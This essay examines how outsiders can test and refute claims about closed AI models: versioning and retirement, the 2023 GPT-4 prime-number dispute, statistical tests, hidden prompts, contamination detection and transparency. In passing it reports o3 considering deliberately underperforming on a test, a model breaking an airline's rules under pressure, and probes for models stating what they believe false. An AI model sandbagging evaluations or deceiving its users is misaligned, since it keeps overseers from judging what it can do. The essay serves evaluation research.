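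What an AI reader reports is much easier to check than what it overlooks. A person can look up every quotation in a list of 50 suspicious runs in about a day. To look for problems the AI missed, people can read a random sample of the transcripts it passed as harmless. Suppose they read 300 and find nothing wrong. If 1% or more of those transcripts were bad, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the true share is probably below 1%. A collection of a million transcripts could still contain thousands of bad ones.

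AI readers can also agree because they share the same errors. When Shi and colleagues had a model score the same record twice, the scores typically differed by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by only 0.08 when a different model gave the second score. But repeating the scoring with one model evens out only its random errors, just as having Maskelyne's assistant time the same star three times would even out his random slips but not his constant delay. A different model is a better second observer, unless it learned the same habits from similar training data. People also need to read some of the transcripts, preferably people who disagree about what to look for.

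AI readers have a further difficulty with closed models, because the record may omit the models' written reasoning. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.51 on the measure of whether an agent's experiments answered questions it had written down. Opus 5 was not necessarily a careless researcher. Shi and colleagues warn that a model scores low on this measure if its record omits its reasoning, and their method can't distinguish unrecorded reasoning from reasoning that never took place.

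They did make their AI reader unusually easy to criticise by publishing the converted records of every run they scored, along with each request to the reader and each response. Anyone who doubts a verdict can look up the lines behind it or give the same record to another model. When a company has its own AI read its private logs and announces that it found nothing serious, critics can examine neither the logs nor the AI reader. A signature or seal on those logs could show that nobody had altered them since it was applied, but not what they contain. Without access to the logs, outsiders can only run the model again and see whether it behaves as the company says.

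## Testing the same model again: versions, retirement and chance

A critic can check an earlier result by running a model again only if it is still the same model. Benzoic acid is easy to retest because many suppliers sell the same substance. But a critic of a closed model has to request it by name, and the provider decides which model that name refers to.

### What a model's name refers to

Providers deliberately change which model some names refer to. According to Google's release notes, gemini-pro-latest switched to Gemini 3 Pro Preview in January 2026. Users should expect this of a name that includes "latest", but Google has also redirected dated names. In May 2025, it began sending requests for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to a newer version, so anyone who copied that name from an earlier paper would have reached a different model from the one the paper described.

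It is even harder to establish which version of a chat app was tested. Michaelov and colleagues note that OpenAI has not always announced changes to ChatGPT or made them for all users at once, and that some products also adapt to a user's past conversations. They also count differences in hardware and software as part of the versioning problem.

Such differences matter because even a model with unchanged weights can give different answers on different machines. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up very long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and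 how many other customers' requests the machine is handling. The differences are usually tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

Providers can also round the model's weights, for example from 16 bits each to 4, to save memory. This rounding, called quantization, can change the answers more noticeably. Providers of closed models rarely disclose such details. Someone who runs an open-weight model still has to deal with rounding, but can record the chip, the software and the precision, and can keep a copy of the weights in case the developer withdraws them.

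### The prime-number dispute of 2023

In the summer of 2023, many GPT-4 users believed that the model had got worse. Some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save money, which the company denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then seemed to confirm the decline. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered all four under fixed names, so the researchers could send each the same questions.

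One task was to say whether a number, such as 17,077, is prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this a complete reversal. Fortune (2023) gave the same figures but reported that the researchers had asked repeatedly about the single number 17,077.

Chen and colleagues had published their questions and the models' answers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, used these data to show that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program could have scored 100% by always answering yes, or 0% by always answering no, without doing any arithmetic. They then gave the same four models 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime). They found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost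 every number composite, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In their view, all four models were equally bad at the task, and only the direction of their guesses had changed.

The final version of the paper, from October 2023, adds 500 composite numbers. The last column of this table follows from the other two if the results for the primes stayed the same:

| Model | Primes only (first version) | Primes and composites (final version) | Composites only (calculated) |
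|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 49.6% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 76.2% | 65.6% |

(The paper's own breakdown for GPT-4 in June agrees with the table, apart from a slip in which 49.9 and 48.8 add up to 99.7.)

GPT-4's score still falls, from 84.0% to 51.1%. But a model could score about 84% on an equal mix of primes and composites without checking for primes, by calling every number that ends in an even digit or a 5 composite and every other number prime. All numbers in this range with those endings are composite, and they make up about 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 in March got numbers divisible by 2 or 5 right, and they show it failing on 4,323, which is divisible by 3. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with any factor below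 30 to rule out such shortcuts, which would explain why the March version did so much worse on their test. It is only a conjecture that GPT-4 used this shortcut, but anyone can test it by sorting the published answers by the last digit of the number in each question.

The mix of numbers can even change which version scores higher. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so "composite" is usually the right answer. On numbers drawn at random from that range, the rates in the table imply that GPT-4 would have scored about 73% in March and 89% in June. The same behaviour could therefore have supported a headline that GPT-4 had improved.

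A small change inside a model can also cause a large change in the results of a test like this. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 to reduce chance. At that setting, the software raises each word's probability to the tenth power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a model initially gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, it will answer yes about 98% of the time, and an update that swaps the two probabilities will reduce that to about 2%.

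Chen and colleagues attributed part of the change to how GPT-4 followed instructions. They had asked it to think step by step. In March it did so and wrote 638 characters on average, but in June it wrote about four, usually just the answer. Without that instruction, even the March version scored 59.6%. They found the same pattern when GPT-4 had to count the numbers of a certain kind in an interval, a question it could not answer with yes or no. Its score on that task fell from 83.6% to 35.2%.

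Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a model's capabilities differ from its behaviour. A model gains most of its capabilities in the first, expensive round of training, and later fine-tuning can bring them out or suppress them. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence in the paper that GPT-4 had lost a capability. They were right, but failures alone could never have shown such a loss. They also accepted that the distinction is little help to someone whose software has stopped working.

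Both sides did well by Popper's standards. Chen and colleagues published a claim along with the record others needed to attack it. Narayanan and Kapoor found the flaw, tested their own explanation on the same models, and thanked Chen and colleagues for making this easy. The final version of the paper had a better test.

Outsiders can no longer run that test on any of the four models. OpenAI shut down both versions of GPT-3.5 on 13 September 2024 and the March version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. It scheduled the June version of GPT-4 to shut down on 23 October 2026, and the tracking site endoflife.date lists that version as retired since that day.

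### What developers promise about old models

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants. Previews may get as little as two weeks. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for the dates, and someone on its community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". Customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model through the sales team. OpenAI can remove models from the ChatGPT app much sooner than from the API. It removed GPT-4o from the app in February 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

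Anthropic gives less notice, at least 60 days, but it also names the earliest date on which it might retire each current model, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is 9 November 2027. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models and says it hopes to make them public again at some point. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It said it retires models because of the cost of serving many at once.

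Claude Opus 3 is the one exception Anthropic has described so far. Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app, and to others on request through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic does not promise to do the same for other models.

The promise to preserve weights is valuable because nobody can retest a model whose weights no longer exist. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, points out that the promise lapses if Anthropic ceases to exist, and suggests that the company arrange for someone else to take over the weights if that happens. Until Anthropic reopens its old models, their weights are like Cavendish's unpublished papers, safe but usable only by their owner.

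Google's practice is the most awkward for critics. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts the company's announcements, reports that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026. On the same day Google announced that requests for Gemini 4 Argon would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. This keeps customers' software running. But a researcher who reruns old code on a retired Claude model gets an error message, and knows at once that the test cannot be repeated. With Gemini, the same researcher gets a full set of results from another model. (Google's separate cloud platform does typically return an error.)

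Recent research is already losing its models:

| Model | Result that depends on it | When outsiders lose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | It broke an airline's rules under pressure about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 October 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | As a reader of logs, it found 24 of 25 faulty airline tasks | 30 November 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | It was the better model in the airline comparison | 1 December 2026 |
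| o3 | It considered doing badly on a test on purpose | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Its reported scores on one set of mathematics problems range from 84.7% to 98.9% | 11 December 2026 |

The dates apply to the developers' own APIs, and other companies that host Claude models set their own. Once GPT-5 is retired, outsiders who want to know why its reported scores differ so much will have only the records of the old runs.

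A model can also stay available while the conditions of an old test disappear. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its API, and the new version rejects any request that includes it. Testers can no longer use that API to repeat a test run at temperature 0.1, and they must accept however much chance the provider has chosen.

### How a claim about a rate can be refuted

Chance raises a difficulty for Popper's logic. If a developer claims that a model answers 90% of questions correctly, no result strictly contradicts this. Such a model could get 100 questions wrong in a row, though the probability is only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. As Buchholz and Raidl put it, a claim about a probability is not a universal statement like "all ravens are black", so falsification does not directly extend to it.

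Popper knew this in 1934 and proposed another rule of method to solve it. Scientists should decide to treat extremely improbable outcomes as if the theory ruled them out, and should never attribute a reproducible effect to luck. A claim that fails in this way is "practically falsified". Like the decision to accept a basic statement, this decision can be mistaken, and further tests can reverse it.

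The rule needs some care, because every exact outcome is improbable. Even if the 90% claim is true, any particular sequence of 90 right and 10 wrong answers has a probability of less than one in 100 trillion. Before they can set a cut-off, testers therefore have to choose which feature of the result counts, such as the number of right answers, and how improbable is improbable enough. (Buchholz and Raidl refer to the philosopher Donald Gillies, who tried to formulate a more exact rule in 1971.)

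Suppose a tester gives a closed model 100 tasks in March, and it gets 90 right. In June the tester sends another 100 tasks of the same kind, and it gets 78 right. If nothing has changed, the best estimate of the model's rate comes from pooling the two batches:

pooled rate = (90 + 78) ÷ 200 = 0.84

The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce between two such batches:

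standard error = √(0.84 × 0.16 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.052

z = (0.90 − 0.78) ÷ 0.052 ≈ 2.3

The observed difference is about 2.3 times the typical chance difference. If the rate had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02).

This is fairly good evidence that the rate changed. It does not mean there is a 2% probability that the rate is the same, and someone who monitors 50 unchanging products should expect about one such result. A 2% probability is also not extremely low, so under Popper's rule the tester should try to reproduce the drop. If both versions are still available and another 100 tasks on each give the same scores, p falls to about 0.001. If the provider has retired the March version, the tester can only add runs of the June one. Even a million more June runs, with 78% correct, would raise z only to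 about 2.9, because the March sample would still have only 100 runs.

The calculation also assumes that the two batches contain different tasks. If the tester used the same 100 tasks both times, the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed. If 12 tasks went from right to wrong and none went the other way, p is about 0.0005, the chance of getting the same side every time in 12 tosses of a fair coin. If 22 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, p is about 0.05. The scores are 90 and 78 in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each task to tell which happened.

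A tester can also easily miss a real change. If the true rate fell from 90% to 85%, a tester comparing two batches of 100 tasks would detect the drop at the usual 5% significance threshold only about one time in five. To raise this chance, called the power of the test, to 80%, the tester would need nearly 700 tasks in each batch.

No amount of this data can identify the cause of the change. The developer may have updated the weights, rounded them more coarsely or changed a hidden system prompt. The June tasks may have been harder, or the grading script may have broken. Any of these could produce the same two scores. GPT-4's fall from 97.6% to 2.4% on the prime-number questions was far too large to be chance, yet most people who read about it drew the wrong conclusion. Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time while keeping everything else fixed, and only the provider can do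 that with a closed model.

### Checking which model an interface serves

Testers can detect more changes by comparing the answers themselves than by comparing only how many were right. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the interface in question and from a reference copy of the model the provider claims to serve. The test then checks whether answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources.

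Here is a simplified version with one prompt, which asks for the name of a colour. The reference copy answers "blue" 7 times out of 10 and "red" 3 times, and the interface does the reverse. Count two answers as similar only if they are identical. Two answers drawn at random (with replacement) from the same source match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and one from each source with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The test statistic is

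0.58 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.32,

and it would be 0 if both sources gave the two answers equally often. To find out whether 0.32 is large, the tester can shuffle the 20 answers between the sources many times and recalculate. About 18% of shuffles give a result at least as large, so ten answers to one prompt prove very little. Combining many prompts makes the test much stronger.

Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and fine-tuning, using an average of 10 answers per prompt. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. The 11 services were not necessarily worse, since a provider may have a good reason to alter a model. The other 20 may have made changes that the test missed.

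Gao and colleagues could do this because anyone can run Llama and produce the reference answers. With a closed model, outsiders can only compare the interface's current answers with its earlier ones. This is still worth doing because it can reveal an unannounced update without anyone grading the answers. But the customer in the melting-point example would have evidence only that today's blend differs from yesterday's, and still couldn't tell whether either was the one on the label.

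A provider who wanted to cheat could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model. Testers can make this harder by using new prompts that look like ordinary requests, but then they need new reference answers, which they cannot get if the model is closed and has been retired.

### Why many published studies are hard to repeat

Providers cause only some of the trouble. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 on applying language models to tasks such as writing and repairing code. They looked for seven kinds of warning sign, which they call reproducibility smells, including dead links to code, vague descriptions of the data, and failures to record software versions or model settings.

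Siddiq and colleagues found persistent gaps in all these areas, including in how carefully researchers recorded versions, although practice had improved modestly in recent years. Some conferences award badges to papers whose authors share their materials. They found that a badge often meant the materials existed, but did not reliably mean they would run properly or still be usable years later.

A smell is a reason to expect trouble, but it is weaker evidence than a failed attempt to repeat the study. To judge the code, for example, Siddiq and colleagues opened each repository and inspected its files and instructions. They chose not to single out papers in their text, but they published their detailed data, so a researcher who thinks they judged a paper unfairly can look up the verdict and dispute it.

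Researchers could fix most of these faults with little effort. Michaelov and colleagues ask them at least to report the approximate version of a closed model and the date they used it, so that readers know when not to expect the same behaviour. But no one can rerun a study on a closed model that the provider has since shut down, even with complete code, data and settings. Later critics then have to work with whatever answers the researchers saved, as they now do with GPT-4's answers about prime numbers.

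## Hidden conditions: system prompts, training data and internal mechanisms

Suppose a developer claims that its closed model answers at least 90% of a public set of 500 chemistry questions correctly. An outsider sends all 500 to the current version, and it gets 350 (70%) right. That gap is far too large to be chance. The model may be worse than the developer claimed, but there are other possible explanations. A hidden system prompt may have instructed the model to keep its answers short, a filter may have sent some of the questions to an older model, or the outsider's grading script may have rejected correct answers in an unusual notation.

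### The Duhem problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. It also tests the auxiliary assumptions, which are everything else the experimenter takes for granted. Let t be the claim, r the set-up, a₁ to aₙ the auxiliary assumptions and p the prediction:

If t, r and a₁, …, aₙ together imply p, and p is false, then at least one of t, r, a₁, …, aₙ is false.

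Logic alone doesn't settle which one is false, so somebody has to decide. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that working scientists always start by blaming an auxiliary assumption. Imre Lakatos used Popper's favourite example to argue against him. If the Berlin astronomer Johann Galle had looked where the calculations put Neptune and seen nothing, nobody would have given up Newton's laws. Astronomers could have blamed the earth's atmosphere, or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet.

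Something like this did happen with Mercury, whose orbit also departs slightly from the Newtonian prediction. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, suggested that another unseen planet was responsible. Astronomers looked for this planet, named Vulcan, for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that this time the fault lay in Newton's theory.

Popper answered with another rule of method. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he proposed that scientists may add an auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system easier to test. The assumptions that Neptune and Vulcan existed both pass, since astronomers could look for each planet at a predicted position. His example of a bad assumption was that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. He later conceded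 that even this assumption had some testable consequences, though fewer than relativity, so assumptions of this kind can be more or less bad.

Under this rule, Popper could no longer condemn the Marxists merely for protecting their theory by changing its auxiliary assumptions, because good scientists do that too.

### Excuses that only the developer can check

Suppose the developer of the chemistry model replies that a filter sent 150 of the 500 questions to an older model, which got only 35 of them right. In that case, the intended model got 315 of the remaining 350 right, which is exactly 90%.

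Popper's rule allows this excuse in principle, because the excuse predicts that the routing logs contain 150 entries for that afternoon and that the score will return to about 90% with the filter off. The developer could check both predictions in an hour, but the outsider can't check either.

The explanation may be true, but an outsider can't tell from the developer's email whether the developer checked the logs or made the story up. Critics can't refute the explanation because the developer holds the logs, whereas Adler's theory was irrefutable because of what it claimed. Secrecy therefore also hurts honest developers, who can't get credit for an explanation that nobody else can test.

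In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. This implied that the behaviour would stop once the company restored the prompt, and it did. But it would also have stopped if xAI had fixed some other component and blamed the prompt. The company then promised to publish Grok's prompts. This was a good response because it gave critics something to examine next time, although they still had to trust that the published text was the one in use.

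Developers can remove many of these excuses by stating in advance what the claim is about. If it is about the product as customers receive it, it covers the prompt, filters and tools, and a score of 70% refutes it whichever of them is at fault. If it is about the weights alone, the prompt, filters and tools are auxiliary assumptions. No result can refute the claim if the developer credits the model when the product does well and blames the filter when it does badly.

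### Is it the model, the prompt, a filter or a tool?

Michaelov and colleagues define the credit assignment problem as the difficulty of attributing a closed product's behaviour to the language model inside it. Researchers cannot always separate the model's contribution from that of the rest of the product, even with full access.

Here are invented scores for one model on long multiplications:

| | Without a calculator | With a calculator |
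|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40% | 45% |
| System prompt: "Use the calculator for all arithmetic" | 40% | 98% |

The calculator helps little without the prompt, because the model rarely uses it unprompted, and the prompt alone has no effect. Someone with open weights can test all four combinations in an afternoon. A user of a closed chat app sees only the 98% achieved with both and may conclude that the model itself is good at multiplication.

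Hidden prompts also distort comparisons between products, because language models are extremely sensitive to small differences in wording. The decoding strategy, the procedure for choosing each word from the model's probabilities, distorts comparisons too, and providers of closed models generally don't disclose it.

Testers who use the API can usually write their own system prompt and choose the tools, but they have to trust that the provider has added nothing else. Michaelov and colleagues currently know of no reliable way around this. They suggest providers could offer the bare language model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

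### What the text leaves out

Even a bare model would leave what Michaelov and colleagues call the information restriction problem. A closed product returns text but not the probabilities or internal states behind it. In their example of medical diagnosis, one model gives pneumonia a probability of 97%, while another gives it 51% and a blood clot in the lung 46%. If the software always picks the most likely answer, both models reply "pneumonia", but a doctor who knew the second model's figures would order a scan.

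Testers can recover some of this by repeating a question. If the software picks answers at random according to their probabilities, a tester who asks the second model 400 times will get "pneumonia" about 51% of the time, give or take 2.5 points. But this only works if the provider leaves the probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.1, the same model would answer "pneumonia" about 74% of the time, and a tester who didn't know the temperature would overestimate its confidence.

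Repeated queries can't recover a model's internal states, which a critic would need to test whether the model states something it believes to be false. On an open-weight model, researchers can record the internal activity while it processes true and false sentences, look for a pattern that separates them, and alter that pattern to see whether the answers change. This may not work, and people will argue about whether the pattern counts as a "belief". But they can examine the model themselves to settle such questions, whereas critics of a closed model have only its developer's reports of the internal activity.

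### When the test was in the training data

A good score needs an explanation as much as a bad one does. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the training data, the model may simply have memorised them. This is train-test overlap, also known as contamination. In the simplest case, where the model has memorised a share c of the questions and answers a share s of the others correctly,

score = c + (1 − c) × s.

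If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of a test's questions and can solve half of the rest, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. A model that has memorised nothing and can solve 65% of the questions gets the same score. On new questions, however, the first model would score 50% and the second 65%, and a customer's questions are mostly new.

Models don't memorise all their training data, and training on similar questions can teach them a real skill. But memorisation can raise test scores substantially. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes research that found a "cliff like decline" in GPT-4's performance on medium and hard problems, which suggested that its high scores on older benchmarks relied on memory.

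The developer can look for overlap by searching the training data for the test questions, although a search for matching strings of words misses paraphrases. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that the public had adequate information about overlap for 9 of 30 models. For four of these, the developer had released the training data under an open licence, and for the other five, it had published its overlap statistics and its method for measuring them.

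### How well outsiders can detect overlap

Without the training data, outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on the test questions. In one test, researchers hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. A capable model can work out the right answer, but it usually can't deduce which wrong answers the examiner chose. *Beyond the Black Box* reports that commercial models often guessed the exact missing option. This is strong evidence that the models had seen those questions, but the method only works on multiple-choice tests, and it may miss questions that a model has memorised but can't recite.

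Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, designed a more general test that needs only text. It goes like this:

1. Take a document from the dataset in question, stop at some word, and see whether the model predicts the next token correctly.
2. Put a few similar documents from the same dataset in front of it and try again.
3. Count the places where this extra context turned a wrong prediction into a right one, and those where it turned a right one into a wrong one.

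Extra context usually helps a model predict unfamiliar text, because the model picks up the style and vocabulary, but it tends to interfere when the model has memorised the text. The score is the share of changed predictions that context made worse. In a patent from the training data of a small open model, context corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent from 2025, which could not have been in the training data, it corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09.

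On 11 open models with known training data, the method scored datasets the model had seen higher than datasets it hadn't about 95% of the time. Lau and colleagues then tried it on five recent commercial models, using at most 3,200 requests per evaluation. It was unreliable on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method relies on prefill, which lets the tester write the start of the model's answer, but without the extra documents, 93% of Claude's replies were still in the voice of an assistant and didn't continue the text. The expected token appeared in about 1% of places, compared with 73% on open models. For Kimi and two DeepSeek models, the results didn't clearly differ from those for datasets that were probably too new for the models to have seen.

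The test also gave all five models low scores on MMLU, a widely copied exam benchmark, but this doesn't show that they had never seen it. When a model already predicts nearly every word correctly, context has little effect, so the test gets weaker as models improve. Lau and colleagues accept that such evidence can't prove that a developer trained on particular data.

Access to probabilities would not solve the problem. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three leading methods that rely on probabilities, using 25 models with available weights. Only 201 of the 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. One method compares the suspect questions with a set the model has certainly not seen. It wrongly indicated that three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on parts of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, perhaps because the two sets of questions differed in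 style or difficulty. Another method had to generate its own comparison texts, and benchmarks were too small for it to do this well. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistics can't yet replace openness about where the data came from. They could count the mistakes only because developers such as OLMo's had disclosed the sources of their data.

The detectors are subject to the Duhem problem too. *BenchChecker* (2026) analysed 159 leaderboard entries on two bug-fixing benchmarks and found that closed models did significantly worse once it removed the tasks they had probably seen. Memory may well explain the difference. But when a developer had not published its training cutoff date, the analysis assumed a date three months before release. A critic could also ask whether the removed tasks were easier.

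Small changes of wording can also alter a verdict, according to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, recommends that auditors report what text they looked for, what access they had, how they calibrated the detector, its false positive rate, and how long the benchmark had been public at the training data cutoff. Even a good audit covers only past training, so it can't certify that the next version will be free of contamination.

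### What developers disclose

Developers could settle much of this by publishing the overlap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored did so adequately.

The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses. Thirty-four cover how the model is made, including data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how it is distributed and used. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their main model as of May 2025, and the researchers compiled reports on six others. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

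The 13 companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100 on the Index. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. Twelve of the companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests.

The average had fallen 17 points from 58 in 2024, but the two years' scores are not directly comparable. Stanford University (2025) pointed out that the criteria had changed. Fifty-five of the 100 questions were new and only nine were unchanged. The group of companies was also different, and fewer of them wrote their own reports. Some of the decline did reflect less disclosure, however. OpenAI had named its computing provider in 2024 but no longer did, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data.

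Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents this edition as current, and no newer one had appeared by early December 2026. The scores therefore don't cover models such as GPT-6 Astra. Wan and colleagues expected the EU's training-data forms to improve matters, but OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra gives size bands and names one dataset, which doesn't help anyone looking for a particular test question in the training data.

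The Index also shows how little open weights guarantee about the rest:

| Company | Weights | Total score (of 100) | How it obtained its data (of 12) | Size, languages, subjects and access (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 11 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 4 | 1 |
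| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 2 | 1 |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released their weights and still scored below OpenAI, and well below Writer, which kept its weights private. DeepSeek and Alibaba might have scored higher if they had submitted reports, but Meta did submit one. More recently, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the official open-source definition requires. Such disclosure is possible, since a Swiss public consortium released its model's weights, data and training code.

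Companies have reasons for secrecy. Google, for example, told Wan and colleagues that details of its training data could help people poison it, and that technical figures could reveal trade secrets. These are fair reasons for not publishing a training set, but much weaker reasons for withholding how much of a benchmark appears in it. A developer could announce that 4% of a benchmark's questions were in the training data without revealing anything else about the data.

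### Stars, horses and closed models

A defender of closed models could object that this requires more access than scientists usually have. Astronomers know what stars are made of without directly observing their interiors, and psychologists can study memory without examining the brain. Nor do they know the full history of any star or person.

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner. Hans had been reacting to tiny movements that people made without noticing when he reached the right number. Pfungst discovered this by changing one condition at a time, without examining the horse's internal mechanisms.

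Testers can likewise vary anything they send to a closed model, by rewording or translating a question or reversing the order of its options. This is enough to test many claims about how a product responds to its users. But while Pfungst could send the questioner out of sight, testers can't remove a hidden system prompt and may not know that it is there.

Astronomers studying the sun could check a puzzling result with different detectors and other kinds of measurement. From the late 1960s, Raymond Davis's detector in a South Dakota gold mine registered only about a third of the neutrinos (particles from the reactions that power the sun) that theory predicted. The fault could have been in the theory of the sun, in the detector or in the physics of neutrinos, and it took about thirty years to find out which. Different detectors built by other groups also found too few neutrinos. Measurements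 of vibrations at the sun's surface supported the theory of its interior. In 2001 and 2002, a detector in Canada showed that most of the neutrinos had changed, on their way to Earth, into types that Davis's detector could not register.

Researchers studying solar neutrinos had no direct access to the sun's interior, but they could test each possible explanation independently, and nobody could stop the neutrinos from arriving. Providers of closed models, by contrast, decide what outsiders can observe. They restrict access to output probabilities, and according to Lau and colleagues, some have withdrawn prefill from their newer models.

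Astronomers also rely on laboratory results, since an element absorbs the same colours of light in a laboratory as it does in a star. Researchers can similarly study open models and apply the results to closed ones. However, the overlap test worked well on small open models but failed on Claude.

A model's test result means less if the questions were in its training data, just as an exam result means less if the candidate has already seen the questions. Psychologists often solve this problem with people by writing new questions. Outsiders can do the same for a closed model as easily as for an open one, and this is probably their best protection against overlap. However, they have to send the questions to the provider, which may train later models on them if its terms and the user's settings allow. Testers can delay overlap by keeping the questions secret from everyone else, but then nobody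 else can criticise the questions.

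## Who may test and publish: chosen evaluators, restricted logs and sealed records

Testers who keep their questions secret and developers who keep their logs secret are both asking other people to trust them, and either may have a good reason. Two of the six conditions for public criticism, freedom to test and publish and an answer to criticism, depend mostly on which reasons for secrecy people accept and on who decides.

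### Reasons for secrecy

Some records could help people do harm. If a transcript shows a model working out how to break into a hospital's computers, a reader could follow the same steps. Other records, such as a list of requests that a filter fails to catch, would weaken a defence. Logs of ordinary use contain customers' medical questions and company documents. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, since a job, a town and a rare illness can together identify one person. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, since a competitor could, for example, train its own model on another model's written reasoning.

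These reasons don't all justify the same amount of secrecy. A software flaw becomes much less dangerous once people have installed a fix, so security researchers commonly report it privately, give the company a fixed period to repair it (often 90 days), and then publish. A patient's need for privacy doesn't end, but a researcher who has promised confidentiality can still read the log. Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to keep records from a regulator than from competitors. None of these reasons seems to justify hiding how many times a developer ran a test.

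Publishing a test can ruin it. Kirgis and colleagues mention cybersecurity agents that were supposed to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof, but found the string in online blogs. Keeping the tasks secret prevents this, but it also hides faulty tasks. Researchers found the faulty airline tasks because they could read them.

As a compromise, the owner of a secret test can publish a random sample of its questions. Suppose the owner publishes 50 of 500 questions and critics find faults in 10. The share of faulty questions in the whole test is then probably between about 10% and 34%, so critics know that the scores need correcting. The owner has to replace the 50 published questions, and somebody has to check that the sample was random. Owners can also publish the whole test when they retire it, though by then providers may have retired the models tested on it.

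### A few chosen evaluators

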